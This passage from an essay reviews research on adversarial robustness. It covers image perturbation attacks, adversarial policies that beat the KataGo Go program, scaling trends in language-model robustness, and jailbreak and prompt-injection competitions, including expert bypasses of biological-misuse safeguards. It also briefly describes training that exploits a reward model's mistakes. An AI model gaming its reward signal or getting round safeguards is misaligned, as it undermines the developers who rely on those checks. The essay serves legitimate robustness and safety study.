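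But adversarial robustness can be hard to measure, even with an exact definition. According to Gilmer and colleagues, later attacks had shown by 2018 that 18 proposed defences were less robust than their designers had reported. Some papers reported that a model resisted a stronger attacker better than a weaker one. This is impossible if both attacks are optimal, since the stronger attacker can always copy the weaker one. Shared attack suites and leaderboards have since made such mistakes easier to catch.

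Progress has also been slow. Researchers first described these attacks on image classifiers in 2013, and the best of those CIFAR-10 models still misclassifies about a quarter of test images under attack. Defenders of the research can reply that we can measure this slow progress only because the target is precise. That is a good reason to keep the benchmark, but a weaker one for putting off other work on robustness until someone solves this problem.

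Much of the precision is lost outside image classification. A rephrased sentence has no obvious equivalent of a pixel radius, and a small edit such as adding "not" can reverse the correct answer. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) reports that deliberate attempts to break AI models regularly miss weaknesses before deployment, and that the quality of these attempts depends on the testers' skill. Organisations must then decide what to do with partial evidence.

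Gilmer and colleagues suggest instead leaving some kinds of transformation out of training and testing the model on those, which is also measurable. They consider this more reliable than estimating a worst case, though still limited, and concede that a model could pass such a test and still be easy to attack.

### What carries over from small perturbations

The evidence is weakest for the claim about methods. Gilmer and colleagues observe that the best defences against norm-ball attacks essentially train on the evaluation metric and seem not to generalise to other attackers. When they changed only background pixels, leaving each digit legible, the accuracy of Mądry and colleagues' adversarially trained digit network fell to zero. When they drew random lines across the images, it took a median of six tries to cause an error. On photographs, adversarial training improves robustness to noise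 but reduces robustness to fog, and it brings little or no benefit on most natural shifts.

Researchers debated the claim about understanding in 2019, when Distill, an online machine-learning journal, published a discussion of the paper by Ilyas and colleagues. In a comment, Justin Gilmer and Dan Hendrycks argued that the paper's main hypothesis was a special case of the already well-accepted idea that models fail under distribution shift because they rely on superficial correlations. They saw adversarial examples as the product of a worst-case analysis of distribution shift. They urged researchers to stop concentrating on small gradient-based perturbations and to design harder and more varied tests.

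Engstrom and colleagues, the same team as Ilyas et al., fully agreed that norm-bounded perturbations are a very small subset of the changes a model should withstand. They defended studying these perturbations for a different purpose, to show that models rely on patterns people can't perceive. They expected other families of perturbation to expose more such patterns. Fixing "bugs" alone would not remove these patterns, they added, so developers also have to make sure that a model learns the right features.

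The two sides disagreed more about what to study next than about the facts. The reply makes a good case that small perturbations can reveal something about how models work, even if defences against them don't transfer. In a footnote to the 2018 paper, Goodfellow similarly calls such work useful basic research that may later matter for security. But small perturbations can't expose a model's reliance on backgrounds and other features too large for them to change.

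### Why AI safety researchers care about the worst case

AI safety researchers have a reason to care about worst-case errors even when there is no human attacker. *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023), an essay from the non-profit research institute FAR.AI, points out that many proposals for alignment (making AI systems act as people intend) use one model to train or check another. For example, a reward model may score the answers of the system in training. Training then pushes that system toward answers that score well, including ones that exploit the reward model's mistakes, so the training process acts as an attacker. The essay rates this risk as high when a learned model supplies the training signal, and lower when the system only imitates human examples.

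FAR.AI's researchers warn that worst-case robustness may continue to lag behind average performance, contrary to a common assumption that more capable systems will become robust on their own. They count adversarial robustness as solved if nobody can practically exploit AI systems to cause a catastrophe, which they describe as a low bar. Their subjective estimates were a 20% chance that it would be solved before transformative AI, 45% that it would be solved afterwards and 35% that it never would be. They also give reasons for optimism. Pretraining often makes image classifiers more robust, and current vulnerabilities may come from limited competence and fade as systems improve.

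The essay's recommendation departs from the first-step argument. FAR.AI was more enthusiastic about alignment methods that would tolerate vulnerable models, because a great deal of research on adversarial robustness had already made only modest progress. So someone can accept that worst-case failures are dangerous without concluding that researchers should begin with small perturbations.

Salvatore and colleagues come closer to the original argument. In 2026 they described adversarial examples as a "prototypical warmup problem of misalignment at the level of perception", because networks confidently accept vastly more images as cats than people do. They add that making AI behave well across all possible text and images may be even harder than the image problem, which researchers have failed to solve in more than a decade. The analogy is a reason to expect alignment to be difficult, but it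 doesn't show that solving the image problem would help align AI with human intentions, and their experiments did not test that.

### Superhuman Go programs and attempts to repair them

FAR.AI's main evidence that capability doesn't bring robustness comes from the board game Go. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) describes opponents trained specifically to defeat KataGo, a program that plays far better than any human. One of them won 97% of its games against KataGo after training with less than 14% of the compute used to train KataGo. It lost to human amateurs, but it led KataGo to misjudge the safety of a ring-shaped group of stones. As far as the researchers knew, nobody had exploited this weakness before, although professionals and enthusiasts had used KataGo since 2019.

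In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024), Tseng, McLean and colleagues studied three ways to fix the weakness. They considered Go a favourable case because the programs' average play is already superhuman and the rules limit an attacker to legal moves. The aim of the game is also to play well against hostile opponents, so there is no basic conflict between ordinary and worst-case performance. Finally, they started with a known weakness that people can easily teach a novice to avoid.

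KataGo's developer had already added positions from the known attack to the program's training. Tseng and colleagues alternately improved an attacker and a defender over nine rounds. They also built a new program around a vision transformer to test whether KataGo's convolutional network caused the vulnerability. They then trained new adversaries against each of the resulting programs. "Search" in the table is the number of positions the defending program examines before each move.

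| Repair | New adversary | Search | Adversary's wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training on known attack positions | A different kind of attack | 512 | 91% |
| Training on known attack positions | A variant of the ring attack | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | A variant, trained without access to earlier rounds | 512 | 81% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | A variant, continuing the series | 65,536 | 42% |
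| Vision transformer | A variant of the ring attack | 65,536 | 78% |

The repairs did make attacks harder. The adversary that won 81% of its games against the program from the nine rounds won only 4% when that program searched 4,096 positions. Training against any one fixed attack was also effective and took little compute. But the program learned to handle the examples it had seen without learning the general idea of a ring, which human players pick up easily. In the nine rounds, finding new attacks took 18 times as much compute as training the defences, so Tseng and colleagues suggest looking for ways to generate many different attacks with less compute. They also suggest training methods that expose a program to a wider variety of opponents.

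These results strongly support the claim that a system can perform excellently on average and still fail in simple, repeatable ways, but they give weaker support to the first-step argument. The attacks in Go are whole strategies made of legal moves, not tiny changes to an input, and a defence against one version of a strategy often failed against another. If defences transfer this poorly within one game, we should not expect a defence against small pixel changes to protect a model from new viewpoints without direct evidence. Go is also a single domain, and all the programs learned mainly by playing against themselves, which may have left them with a shared blind spot.

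### Whether larger language models become robust

Language models offer a broader test of whether worst-case robustness improves with average performance. *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (Howe, McKenzie and colleagues, 2024) reports attacks on models from two families across several classification tasks. In the Pythia family, which ranged from 7.6 million to almost 12 billion parameters, the effect of size depended on the task. On film reviews, an attack succeeded almost every time against the smallest model and less than 20% of the time against the largest. On a task that asks which of two words is longer, accuracy without an attack rose from 87.6% for the smallest model to 96.0% for the largest, but larger models were not visibly more robust. On spam detection, the attack succeeded more often against one model than against another that was more than fifty times smaller.

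Adversarial training worked much more reliably. On several tasks, five rounds of it cut attack success from above 90% to below 20%, and accuracy on ordinary text usually stayed the same or improved. This is some of the best evidence that a method studied on image perturbations is useful elsewhere, though it shows transfer to attacks on text, not to natural shifts. Larger models needed fewer attacked examples to reach a given level of robustness, but more compute. They also kept most of their robustness when the attack changed slightly, but no model did so reliably when the attack changed more.

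Attackers had the advantage at every model size Howe and colleagues studied. When the defender doubled the compute used for adversarial training, the attacker could keep the same success rate with less than double the compute. The advantage shrank as models grew, so defenders might eventually gain the advantage if the trend continues, but this extrapolates from fairly small models, mostly classifiers.

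Public competitions, in which many people try to make commercial models break their rules, provide evidence from much stronger systems. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) found little or no consistent correlation between capability and robustness. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025) uses data from the same competition and gives an R² of 0.097, so capability accounts for about a tenth of the variation in robustness. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) found an equally weak correlation in a later competition, where more capable models were slightly harder to attack (r = −0.31), but the result was not statistically significant (p = 0.3). The r and p values imply a sample of about 13 models, which is too few to rule out a moderate relation.

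The second competition also suggests that comparing models from different companies can hide a tendency for attacks to succeed less often against more capable models. Among Anthropic's Claude 4.5 models, attacks succeeded 1.3% of the time against Haiku, the smallest, 1.0% against Sonnet, and 0.5% against Opus, the most capable. Capability may not be the cause, since developers may have put more work into defending the stronger models.

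*Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming* (2025) provides the strongest evidence against a permanent lag. It tested more than 600 pairs of attacking and target models and found that attack success fell sharply once the target was more capable than the attacker. Human attackers, whose abilities stay roughly fixed, may therefore become less effective against future models. But more capable models were also better attackers, and worst-case robustness depends on the strongest attacker available.

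Robustness has clearly improved where developers have worked on it. The UK AI Security Institute tested two leading systems released six months apart, and the time its experts needed to find a general way around the safeguards against biological misuse rose from 10 minutes to more than seven hours. The institute attributes differences of this kind mainly to the effort companies put into defences, not to capability, though it still found such a weakness in every system it tested. Average performance also improved quickly over a similar period. The best models' success rate on software tasks that take a person at least an hour rose from under 5% in late 2023 to over 40% by mid-2025. The two improvements are measured in different units, so these figures don't show which was faster.

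Robustness can also lag behind accuracy when there is no attacker. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested 15 models, released over about two years, on web research and customer-service tasks. Accuracy rose substantially, but an overall reliability score, which combines robustness with consistency and the ability to predict failure, improved only a little. They measured robustness as accuracy under changed conditions divided by ordinary accuracy. Most models coped well with failing tools and altered data formats, but some remained sensitive to harmless rewording of their instructions. Larger models were generally more robust, though smaller models were often at least as consistent.

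Rabanser and colleagues excluded adversarial attacks, so their results don't directly measure worst-case robustness. The results do weaken the argument for starting with attacks on the grounds that attacks are measurable. Rewording an instruction or changing a date format is also a well-specified test, and it measures a failure that ordinary users will encounter.
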